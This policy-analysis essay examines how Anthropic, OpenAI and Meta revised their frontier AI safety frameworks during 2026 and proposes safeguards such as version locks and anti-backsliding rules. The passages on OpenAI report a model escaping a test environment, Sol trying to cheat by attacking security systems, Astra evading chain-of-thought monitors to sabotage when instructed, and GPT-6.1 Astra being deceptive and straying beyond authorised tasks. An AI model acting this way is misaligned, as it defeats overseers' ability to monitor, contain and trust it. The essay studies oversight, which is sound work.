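Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. Some of the changes strengthened oversight. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic said the new threshold would better track the danger it was worried about.

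The threshold for automated AI research changed more often than that. Under the new policy, a model that crosses it counts as "highly capable", which triggers the rules on outside review and Anthropic's promises to delay in response to competitors.

| Version | What counted as reaching the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1, March 2025 | AI R&D-4: a model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. AI R&D-5: a model can dramatically speed up AI progress |
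| 3.0, February 2026 | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same doubling, measured by what AI systems can do and not by how productive researchers are |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help, and also twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much |

The distinction in version 3.1 matters because research has other bottlenecks, such as computing power. If AI made every researcher twice as productive, progress might speed up much less than twofold. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

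Anthropic wrote on its website that neither of the main updates in version 3.1 significantly changed the policy's substance, but in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold. A reader who relied on the website would have had less reason to check the new definition.

Version 3.4 dealt with a different problem. For example, progress might stay at ninefold a year with AI's help when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, since a ninefold gain is two threefold gains in a row. But progress would be no faster than before, so under version 3.4 the threshold would not be met.

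Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should detect the start of runaway improvement, in which better AI builds still better AI at an increasing rate. If AI is only making up for a slowdown elsewhere, the overall trend could remain steady. This reasoning seems right for that purpose. But a company that would make only half as much progress without AI already depends on it heavily, and outsiders might want stronger precautions before progress speeds up. Anthropic wrote in the policy that earlier and easier thresholds might be sensible.

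Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, when models were getting close to the threshold. The evidence comes from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined Anthropic's assessment of the models it had on 15 July, a week after the revision. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

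Anthropic disclosed the revision and its reasons, which counts against the suspicion that it raised the threshold because its models were about to reach it. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the new threshold, and the company gave METR a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR could then publicly question one of Anthropic's main conclusions, which is the kind of scrutiny that version 3.0 was supposed to encourage. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any important finding depended on what it removed.

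### The threshold is met

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold, in an amended prospectus for investors quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

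This weakens the suspicion about version 3.4. If Anthropic had rewritten the threshold to avoid reaching it, the company would have had little reason to declare the threshold met four months later based on a forecast. The policy counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, but Anthropic could easily have waited for better evidence. However, it made the announcement to investors, and securities law gives companies strong reasons not to hide important risks from them.

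The announcement also fits Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might have had to pause after such a declaration. Under version 3.4, it had to take security, monitoring and reporting measures, many of which it was already working on, and to delay only if it was clearly ahead or its competitors were all careful. It's easier for a company to admit that it has crossed a line when the consequences are milder. Critics can use the same facts to argue that Anthropic removed the penalty from a commitment less than nine months before the penalty would have applied.

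The old rules might not have applied at that moment. The 2025 threshold measured progress against the years from 2018 to 2024, while the 2026 version uses other baselines, so Anthropic might have crossed the old threshold earlier, later or not at all. Anthropic might also have invoked the old escape clause by arguing that a competitor was about to cross the threshold without equivalent safeguards.

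Anthropic did slow down in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), still considered stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but argued that developers now had to slow down enough to proceed safely. He proposed legislation that included speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. On 30 November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

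This step is narrower than the one Anthropic promised in version 2.2, which covered training as well as release. Version 3.4 was still the current policy two days later, so the framework did not yet include the pause or any condition for ending it. Anthropic can therefore end the pause without amending the framework.

Even so, the pause is evidence against the view that Anthropic would never hold back a model once it had dropped its commitment. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period. By 5 December the pause was less than a week old, too short to settle the matter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development.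 That framework may give outsiders a firmer basis for judging the company.

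## What did OpenAI and Meta change as their models reached the upper thresholds?

OpenAI's Astra model reached the top threshold of the company's safety framework in 2026, before OpenAI had updated the framework to deal with such a model. OpenAI tightened how it trained, tested and monitored its models, and released Astra in September under the April 2025 version of the framework. It had announced a rewrite in August, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. Meta relaxed its framework's stated consequence of a High rating on 7 April 2026, the day before it released a major new model.

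### What OpenAI had promised

Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High if it could significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical if it could create a new kind of threat. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

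OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development, even if it never intends to release the model. This is harder to meet than the duty to halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, because OpenAI could write a specification quickly without having safeguards that work.

An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives examples of safeguards for High models and lists the security practices they require, but the framework has no equivalent standard for Critical models. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model". This was a forecast rather than a commitment, but it gave readers reason to think that OpenAI would add the missing standard before any model reached Critical.

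OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that version 2 had stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety policies, called the new structure more sensible and welcomed its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. But he objected that OpenAI hadn't said how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Under the framework, OpenAI is supposed to choose a pass mark for each safeguard, but it can decide how high to set the mark and doesn't have to publish it.

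### Has OpenAI used its competitor clause?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the competitor clause for Astra. Using it would have required a public acknowledgement, but when OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, it defended the planned release by citing its own safeguards and did not mention a rival's weaker ones.

The clause is broad. A rival can trigger it by developing a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, even if it never releases the model. OpenAI may then adjust its own safeguards "in that capability area". The text doesn't expressly require the rival's model to be as capable as OpenAI's.

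OpenAI must also share information to show that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, but this ties its minimum to the rival's performance. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 of 100 misuse attempts and the rival's stopped 40, OpenAI could let its figure fall to 50 and still be more protective. The separate condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise should prevent such a large drop. But if most attackers would use the rival's model anyway, OpenAI could argue that overall risk would hardly change.

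OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models and any public evidence of those companies' safeguards. The group could therefore accept a weaker safeguard because similar models are already available. OpenAI would not have formally adjusted its requirements, so the duty to acknowledge an adjustment would not clearly apply. I think this provision is more worrying than the clause, because outsiders might never learn that it had affected a decision.

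### From the July incident to Astra's release

The Hugging Face breach happened in July 2026, when an unreleased model other than Astra escaped from a test environment. OpenAI immediately stopped all research-cluster work in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful work, on its latest models intended for release.

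Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had also shifted resources towards safety. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. When a framework ties safeguards to capability, a developer that underestimates a model will also apply safeguards that are too weak.

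A few weeks later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of test results and expert assessments. It introduced stricter security for its more capable models and paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

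When OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework on 18 August, it gave a sensible reason. It said that training and testing models inside the company becomes more dangerous as they become more capable, and that it wanted one framework to cover safeguards from training through release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time, along with a significant number of other workloads. OpenAI also described a new alarm procedure, in which monitors page the safety, security and research teams if they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

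OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers during training, OpenAI built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

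OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to people defending computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. These restrictions and the earlier pauses were a disadvantage to OpenAI, so the threshold did affect its behaviour.

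### Did OpenAI halt development at Critical?

OpenAI halted only part of Astra's development, but it probably complied with the wording of its framework. A strict reader could argue that all work on Astra should have stopped until OpenAI had produced a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the controls it introduced in August specified that standard, so any work that met them could continue. The framework doesn't state where OpenAI must write down the specification or whether anyone outside the company must see it. OpenAI could also point out that by early August it had found only that Astra might be Critical.

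The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework was in force. OpenAI linked to it and used its definition of Critical when announcing that Astra had reached the threshold. OpenAI had expected to update the framework first, but never did. Outsiders could therefore read the promise to halt but not the standard for ending the halt.

*Path to Astra* sets two goals that are the closest thing to a published standard. The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from attacking well-protected systems with Astra, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI reported that in tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol, its previous leading model. Other filters should catch some of the requests that Astra doesn't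 refuse.

That is a large improvement, but *Path to Astra* gave no pass mark. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI would have delayed the release at 85 percent or gone ahead at 70. Stein-Perlman's 2025 objection applies here. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but outsiders had no published level of assurance to check that conclusion against.

Another test measured whether the model would misbehave without a malicious user. OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and the chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried this in 56 percent of the tests when its normal safeguards were off, whereas Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a detailed safety report on the model, to say more about the limits of its alignment tests. It acknowledged that a lack of observed failures does not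 show that the model is reliable in other settings.

One of OpenAI's main safeguards, however, became less reliable just as Astra reached the threshold that made it necessary. OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling this reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this without being told to, and in the company's tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. A published Critical standard could have stated how much of a decline in the monitors' reliability OpenAI would accept.

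### Stricter practice, old text

OpenAI continued to tighten its practice after the release. On 28 September, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described a full safety case, like those used in aviation or nuclear power, as an aspiration for this documentation.

The same day, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch for safety reasons. It is weaker evidence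 about the framework, which doesn't set out the standard OpenAI applied and lists alignment tests only as examples of the evidence the company might use.

The rewrite of the Preparedness Framework does not appear among the posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page from 7 October to 9 November. Those posts do include a 29 October update to the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, and a 9 November post about a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads.

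OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the company's current safeguards for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors most uses of its models, including all internal uses with tools, because the July incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain the models. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives more detail on how OpenAI isolates and stops its models. The table compares these practices with the framework.

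| Subject | Framework of April 2025 | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access in training | Limits on access are one example of a safeguard | Training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet |
| Monitoring | Another example of a safeguard | Covers all internal uses with tools |
| Stopping research work | No time limit | Model output stops within 35 seconds of an order |
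| Alignment tests before internal use | Examples of possible evidence | Can block internal use of Astra and similar models |
| Safeguards for Critical models | OpenAI must specify them before development continues | OpenAI applied new safeguards to Astra but has not added them to the framework |

Most of the practices in the right-hand column go beyond the published text, so OpenAI could abandon them without amending it. For example, if OpenAI decided that monitoring its less capable models took too much computing power, it could switch the monitors off without having to record the change in a changelog. Employees might object, and OpenAI would risk embarrassment because it has described the monitoring publicly, but it would not have broken its framework.

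OpenAI might want to drop the old framework's duty to halt, which also applies to AI self-improvement. A model is Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI achieve a full generation of progress in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months. Removing this duty would weaken the framework even if the new version made every safeguard in the table compulsory.

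California law probably wouldn't require OpenAI to justify the removal, because its framework under SB 53 is a separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. That document's top tier for cyberattacks uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold but doesn't trigger an automatic halt, and OpenAI may continue development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI promises to justify material updates to this document, and a change to the Preparedness Framework might not count as one. A lawyer could argue that it does, since OpenAI describes its practices as the product of both documents.

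It is also unclear how OpenAI divides responsibility for the framework internally. In *OpenAI preparedness team*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denies this and says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, who all report to Jain. Constantin worries that no single team now has an overview of all the risks. That could make it harder to write a consistent framework, although Jain may be able to provide the overview. The formal revision procedure hasn't changed, because it depends on the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership.

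OpenAI will write its Critical standard after choosing Astra's safeguards and selling access to the model. By then it should know much more about which safeguards work than it did in April 2025, but it will also have a strong reason to write the standard to match the safeguards Astra already has. Critics could check whether any realistic results for Astra would have failed the new standard.

### Meta changed what a High rating means

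Under its first framework, published in February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model rated Critical, and the entry for one rated High was "Do not release". In version 2, dated 7 April 2026, Meta changed the entry for High to "Deploy with mitigations".

The change is smaller than those labels suggest. Under the first version, Meta would restrict a High model to a small group of researchers until mitigations had brought the risk down to Moderate, and could then release it. For example, if a model gave significant help with a biological weapon, Meta could add filters, retest it, lower its rating and release it. Under the new label, Meta can release the model with the filters in place and leave its rating at High. The public is equally safe if Meta requires equally good filters in both cases.

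The main change is to the default. Under the old rule, if Meta's staff couldn't agree on whether the filters had reduced the risk to Moderate, the model stayed inside the company. Now that the instruction in the heading is to deploy, they are more likely to argue about which mitigations to use than about whether to release the model. The old rule was also easier for outsiders to check, because anyone could have seen that Meta had broken it if the company released a model it still rated High. Now outsiders have to judge whether the mitigations are good enough, usually with much less information than Meta has.

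The condition for release therefore matters more than the label. Requiring a company to reduce the remaining risk to a stated level would preserve most of the old protection, but very little would be left if the company only had to have some mitigations.

There is a good argument for the change. Meta had built its reputation on models whose weights anyone could download. A user who has the weights can remove many of the safeguards, so it makes sense not to release a High model that way. But Meta runs its newer model, Muse Spark, on its own servers, where it can maintain filters, watch for misuse and ban users. A rule suited to downloadable models may be too strict for one that Meta still controls. By the same reasoning, Meta should keep the old rule for any High model whose weights it plans to publish.

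Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April, the day after the new version, which invites suspicion. But a company might well update its framework while preparing a launch, and the dates don't show that the old rule would have stopped the release. That would depend on whether Muse Spark was High before mitigations and whether the mitigations could have brought it down to Moderate. Zhu also found that the revision as a whole strengthened slightly more commitments than it weakened.

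Meta relaxed a rule in its framework while OpenAI's text stayed the same, but the published texts alone aren't enough to judge how either company acted. Over the same months, OpenAI paused training, restricted a product and shelved a model, and the credit for this belongs to its conduct rather than its framework. Meta's new wording doesn't establish that Muse Spark has poor safeguards, because a company can apply strict mitigations under a lenient rule.

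The framework's text matters most for the next model, because by then the company may have different executives, less money or a stronger competitor. Meta has at least told the public what it will do if another model reaches High. OpenAI has not yet written the standard for Critical models in biology or self-improvement. If a model reaches Critical in either category before it does, OpenAI would have to decide again, in the middle of a training run, what its promise to halt requires.

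## Which procedures separate adaptation from escape?

A developer can make its safety framework more credible by limiting its power to change the framework. It could promise to announce changes in advance or let someone outside the company approve them. These limits need to stop a company from dropping a safeguard because a launch is near, while still letting it drop one that doesn't work. US regulators have faced versions of this problem with medical devices, water pollution and clinical trials, and so have countries setting climate targets under the Paris Agreement.

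### Public notice

A notice rule prevents last-minute changes by requiring a developer to publish each new version of its framework some time before it takes effect. If Anthropic had been required to give 60 days' public notice in May 2025, it could not have narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4. It would have had to meet the old standard, delay the release or openly break its policy. Notice also lets employees, customers and researchers object while the company can still change its mind.

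The drawbacks are usually minor. A faulty safeguard stays in place for another two months, and attackers may learn which defence is about to be removed.

But notice gives nobody the power to stop a change, and it does little to constrain a developer that plans further ahead than the notice period. Anthropic debated dropping its pause commitment for about a year, so 60 days' notice would have made little difference. A developer could also announce a weaker version of its framework as a precaution and adopt it only if a commitment became inconvenient. An announced change should therefore lapse if the developer doesn't adopt it on the stated date.

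### Fixing the rules for a model under test

Another option is to forbid a developer from weakening a commitment while one of its models is close to the relevant threshold. This covers the period when the developer has most to gain from a change, but the developer decides when a model is close. Many thresholds have no scale for measuring the distance, so nobody can say, for example, that a model is 80 percent of the way to planning a novel attack on a well-protected target. A developer could also amend its framework just before running tests that could show a model is close. And if its models stayed near a threshold for years, the ban would block honest repairs just when the developer was learning most about the danger.

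Under a *version lock*, the developer judges each model by the version of the framework in force when it first tested that model for dangerous abilities, even if the model was only partly trained at the time. The developer can still amend the framework, but a weaker rule applies only to models first tested after the change. With a lock, Meta could have changed its rule for High models on 7 April 2026, but the old rule would still have applied to Muse Spark's release the next day, assuming Meta had already begun testing the model.

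A developer that sets its threshold after seeing a model's test results can choose one that suits the results. Clinical researchers are supposed to avoid a similar problem by naming a trial's main outcome, the measurement that will decide whether the treatment worked, before they see the results. If they test a worthless drug on 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance that the drug appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Researchers who can choose the main outcome afterwards will therefore usually have a success to report.

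Trial researchers can still amend their plans, and nearly all do. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* examined 100 publicly funded UK trials and found that 90 reported changes to their methods. These trials made 846 changes in total, including 42 in one trial. Many were harmless, such as a clarification that participants must have stopped taking certain antidepressants at least two weeks earlier. A ban on amendments would have obstructed most of these trials for little benefit.

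It is more worrying when researchers change a trial's outcomes after the results are in. *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials* looked at 51 trials with substantive changes to their outcomes. The researchers recorded the change after they had finished collecting data on the main outcome in 31 trials, after publication in 19, and while still enrolling patients in only one. In 46 trials, they did not disclose the change in either the public registry or the published paper. Some may have decided earlier and updated the registry late, but readers could not tell.

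Registration therefore doesn't stop researchers from switching outcomes, but it lets others catch them because the registry keeps the original entry. The few researchers who disclosed a change mostly described the circumstances, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, without explaining why they had chosen the new outcome. Changelogs for safety frameworks often leave out the same kind of explanation.

The comparison with AI fails in one important way. Trial researchers can avoid learning which patients received the drug until they have fixed their plan of analysis, but an AI developer's staff see a model's abilities as they build it and use it every day. By the time formal testing begins, they may have a good idea of how the model will do. The lock should therefore start with the first test during training, not the final round before release.

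Locking each model to one version of a company's framework would leave some models under outdated rules, and the company might have to apply two or three versions at once. It would also give the company more reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold, as Anthropic's old pause commitment did. Only outsiders with access to the test results could tell whether the company was avoiding that conclusion.

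A developer could also evade the lock by calling the same model a new one. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If it had weakened its framework in October, it might have argued that the weaker rules applied to GPT-6.2. The lock should therefore also cover any model the developer makes by training the locked one further.

### Rules that allow only strengthening

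A developer rarely needs to delay a change that makes its framework stricter. US rules for drug trials normally require a company to get an ethics board's approval before it makes a significant change to a trial, but the company can remove an apparent immediate hazard to participants first and report the change afterwards. AI developers could similarly strengthen commitments at once for every model and weaken them only after a delay.

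Many changes, however, make some commitments stricter and others weaker, and a developer could present a weakening as part of a stricter package. Zhu treats such mixed changes as weakenings, which would be a sensible default here too. A developer that didn't want to delay the stricter part could adopt it immediately and the weaker part later.

The Paris Agreement goes further by setting an expectation that countries will only strengthen their climate pledges. Under Article 4.3, each country's next pledge "will represent a progression beyond" its current one and reflect its "highest possible ambition". Article 4.11 lets a country adjust its existing pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Countries write their own pledges, much as AI developers write their own frameworks.

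The Paris Agreement only weakly constrains countries from lowering their climate pledges. Article 4.3 uses "will" where the treaty's firmer duties use "shall", and the agreement's compliance committee cannot punish anyone. Article 4.11 doesn't expressly forbid lowering a pledge, so lawyers disagree about whether a country may do so.

A country can also keep its headline target and change the baseline. Brazil had promised to cut its emissions by 43 percent from their 2005 level by 2030. In December 2020 it repeated the 43 percent but used a higher estimate of its 2005 emissions. This raised its 2030 emissions limit from about 1.2 billion tonnes to about 1.6 billion. After much criticism, Brazil restored the original limit in 2023. Google DeepMind made a similar change to its threshold for AI research when it replaced the pace of 2020 to 2024 with "historical rates".

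Outsiders could catch Brazil weakening its climate pledge because anyone can convert such a pledge into tonnes of emissions. Safety frameworks have no such unit, so if a developer replaces a yearly test by outside experts with constant automated monitoring, reasonable people could disagree about whether it has strengthened or weakened its commitment.

A country also can't repeal Article 4.3 by itself. It can leave the agreement, but only with a year's notice, which the United States gave in January 2025. An AI developer that adopted a rule against weakening its commitments could delete that rule immediately, unless the rule also covered its own repeal.

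### A one-way rule with exceptions

The US Clean Water Act contains a legally binding version of this idea, called *anti-backsliding*. Factories and sewage plants need permits that limit how much pollution they release into rivers. Section 402(o) in the U.S. Code (2018) restricts when regulators can put weaker limits in a renewed or modified permit. It covers limits that an official set case by case and limits based on state standards. Federal regulations extend similar restrictions to most other permit conditions.

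The law has several exceptions. A regulator may weaken a limit if the plant has changed substantially, if new information justifies it, or if the original permit rested on a technical or legal mistake. It may also do so because of events that the plant can't control or reasonably remedy. Another exception covers a plant that installed the required equipment and ran it properly but still couldn't meet the limit. The new limit may then be no weaker than the level the plant achieved. Whatever the exception, the new limit may not breach national guidelines or cause the river to violate its water quality standard.

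The US Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Permit Writers' Manual* (2010), a guide for officials who issue discharge permits, works through an example. A factory's permit allows it to release water with up to 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre, but the factory releases 100 and asks for a limit of 100. The river is already too dirty, but new modelling indicates that it would meet its standard if the factory stayed at or below 75, so the regulator may raise the limit to 75. The river's condition determines how much relief the factory gets.

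This is nearly the opposite of how some AI developers reason about competitors. A factory can't get a weaker limit by arguing that the river is already polluted and its own waste will make little difference, but an AI developer can make much the same argument under a competitor clause. However, a water regulator has authority over every plant along the river, so it can require the others to clean up. No regulator has comparable authority over every AI developer, and there is no agreed standard for catastrophic risk that could serve as the floor.

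Outsiders can take disputes about the anti-backsliding rule to court. In *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, a landowner challenged a permit and lost because the court found that the EPA had properly applied one of the rule's exceptions. The rule also has loopholes. LexBlog describes a case in which an environmental group, NWEA, objected when a regulator deleted an open-ended duty to protect the river that received a plant's waste. The court held that this wasn't backsliding, because the duty was not itself a limit on what the plant could discharge. The EPA has also advised that the rule doesn't cover a limit suspended while someone challenges it.

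Both gaps would matter for AI. A one-way rule that protected only precise commitments would give developers a reason to write vague ones, and a rule that excluded provisional commitments would let them label the difficult ones as drafts. The court cases don't show how much pollution the rule has prevented, so they are better evidence of its weaknesses than of its benefits.

The most serious objection to one-way rules is that developers will promise less if they can never weaken a promise. A permanent ban on weakening would probably have led developers to promise much less in the first safety frameworks.

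A version lock is much less likely to have this effect, because it holds the developer to a promise only for models it has already started testing. A developer that is still nervous could give an ambitious commitment an end date, so that everyone knows how long they can rely on it. For example, it could promise to have outside experts attack its safeguards before every release until the end of 2028. It would then have to renew the promise or let it expire.

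### What should count as a good reason?

The Clean Water Act's exception for new information could be a model for AI frameworks. It applies only if the information was unavailable when the regulator issued the permit and would have justified a weaker limit at the time. Before weakening a commitment, a developer could similarly ask whether it would have promised less if it had had the new information when it made the commitment.

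A developer could pass this test if it discovered that its chemistry filter was blocking thousands of students and missing the real danger. It would fail if its only reason was an upcoming launch, since it always knew that it would launch models. Under the law, revised regulations don't count as new information either. The EPA gives the example of a sewage plant that is violating its limit when the state relaxes the underlying standard. The plant can't use the relaxed standard to justify a weaker limit. Under an equivalent rule, Microsoft could not have halved the frequency of its framework reviews just to align with regulation.

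The table applies three of the rules to earlier changes. It assumes that both companies had begun testing the models concerned.

| Change | 60 days' notice | Version lock | Evidence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic narrows its security standard, May 2025 | The old standard applies when Opus 4 comes out | The old standard applies to Opus 4 | Fails, because Anthropic cited no new test result, attack or incident |
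| Anthropic drops its pause commitment, February 2026 | The change takes effect two months later | Little effect, because no model then required a pause | Passes in part, because dangerous thresholds had proved hard to identify, but competition was an old problem |
| Meta replaces "Do not release" for High models, April 2026 | The old rule applies when Muse Spark comes out | The old rule applies to Muse Spark | Could pass, because Meta now runs its newer model on its own servers |

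Meta's case most closely resembles the exception for a plant that has changed substantially. Meta was releasing a different kind of product, though it may not have discovered anything new about danger.

The Clean Water Act also doesn't count new test methods as new information, which stops a plant from switching to a measurement that makes its waste look cleaner. Copying this rule would have serious drawbacks for AI developers, because they would have to keep using immature early methods such as Anthropic's sixfold buffer. A better rule would let a developer change a test if it adopted the new test before trying it on the model in question and published the results of both tests.

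Developers can manipulate even a well-written requirement to justify revisions with evidence, because they produce most of that evidence. A company could run five studies of a safeguard and publish only the one that makes the safeguard look useless. If the company had to register each study before running it, as researchers do in medicine, outsiders could ask what happened to the other four. The company could still avoid studying a safeguard it suspected was valuable, so it should also have to keep the safeguard unless it can show that the safeguard isn't needed.

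### Agreeing on changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can settle the evidence test before anyone knows the results. A company that sells medical software normally needs a new authorisation for each significant change. This rule suits AI poorly, because developers can often improve a model by retraining it on new data. In 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the original product. The company can then make the changes in the plan without seeking a new authorisation.

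FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what a plan should contain. The company describes each change it intends to make, how it will develop and test the change, and what results the new version must achieve. It also assesses the benefits and risks. The plan doesn't cover a version that misses the required results. A company that departs from its plan may be selling an illegal device, which the FDA can seize.

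Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has already been updated under a plan that let its developers change the program while holding it to the same standard. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated program had to reach the same targets as the original for detecting the disease in patients who had it and ruling it out in those who didn't. The developers tested it on patients whose data they had not used for training and checked that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

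The FDA expects that changing the plan itself will generally require a new review, and recommends that the company supply a summary of the changes and, where practicable, a copy with the changes tracked. Companies can often get a new device authorised by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one, but under the U.S. Code they may compare it only with the version the FDA cleared, not with one its maker later changed under a plan. Otherwise each device could be slightly worse than the last. Safety frameworks can decline in the same way, so outsiders should compare a new version with one from a year or two earlier as well as with its immediate predecessor.

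An AI developer could write a similar plan for its safeguards. Suppose its framework requires people to review every suspicious conversation about biology. The developer could state in advance that it will replace them with an automated monitor if the monitor catches at least 95 of 100 misuse attempts planted by outside testers, and at least as many as human reviewers catch. Once the monitor passes, the developer can switch the same day. Nobody would have to wonder about its motives, because it set the condition before it knew whether the monitor would pass.

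Medical device companies have been slow to adopt these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the plans publicly covered all four elements the researchers looked for. The researchers considered the low uptake a missed opportunity but could not identify the cause. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, with plans for 28 of 168 devices. Neither count shows whether devices with plans are safer.

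AI developers have even less reason to write such plans voluntarily. A plan saves a medical company from asking the FDA for permission again, but AI developers don't need anyone's permission. Medical software also tends to have a narrow task with a known right answer, such as whether a patient has a certain disease. A developer can similarly set a pass mark for a misuse filter, but not for a danger nobody has thought of yet. Predetermined changes would therefore work for safeguards that developers can test often, and much less well for thresholds based on unprecedented abilities.

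### Who should approve a weakening?

If the executives who decide when to release a model also decide whether the evidence justifies changing the framework, they will judge their own request while customers are waiting. An independent approver should have no bonus, budget or promotion that depends on the launch.

Anthropic could get fairly close to this by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust veto changes that weaken the framework. At present, the board only has to consult the Trust. Other developers could use an outside organisation or a committee of directors with no role in releases. Directors still owe duties to the company, though, and outsiders need access to confidential information and time to understand it.

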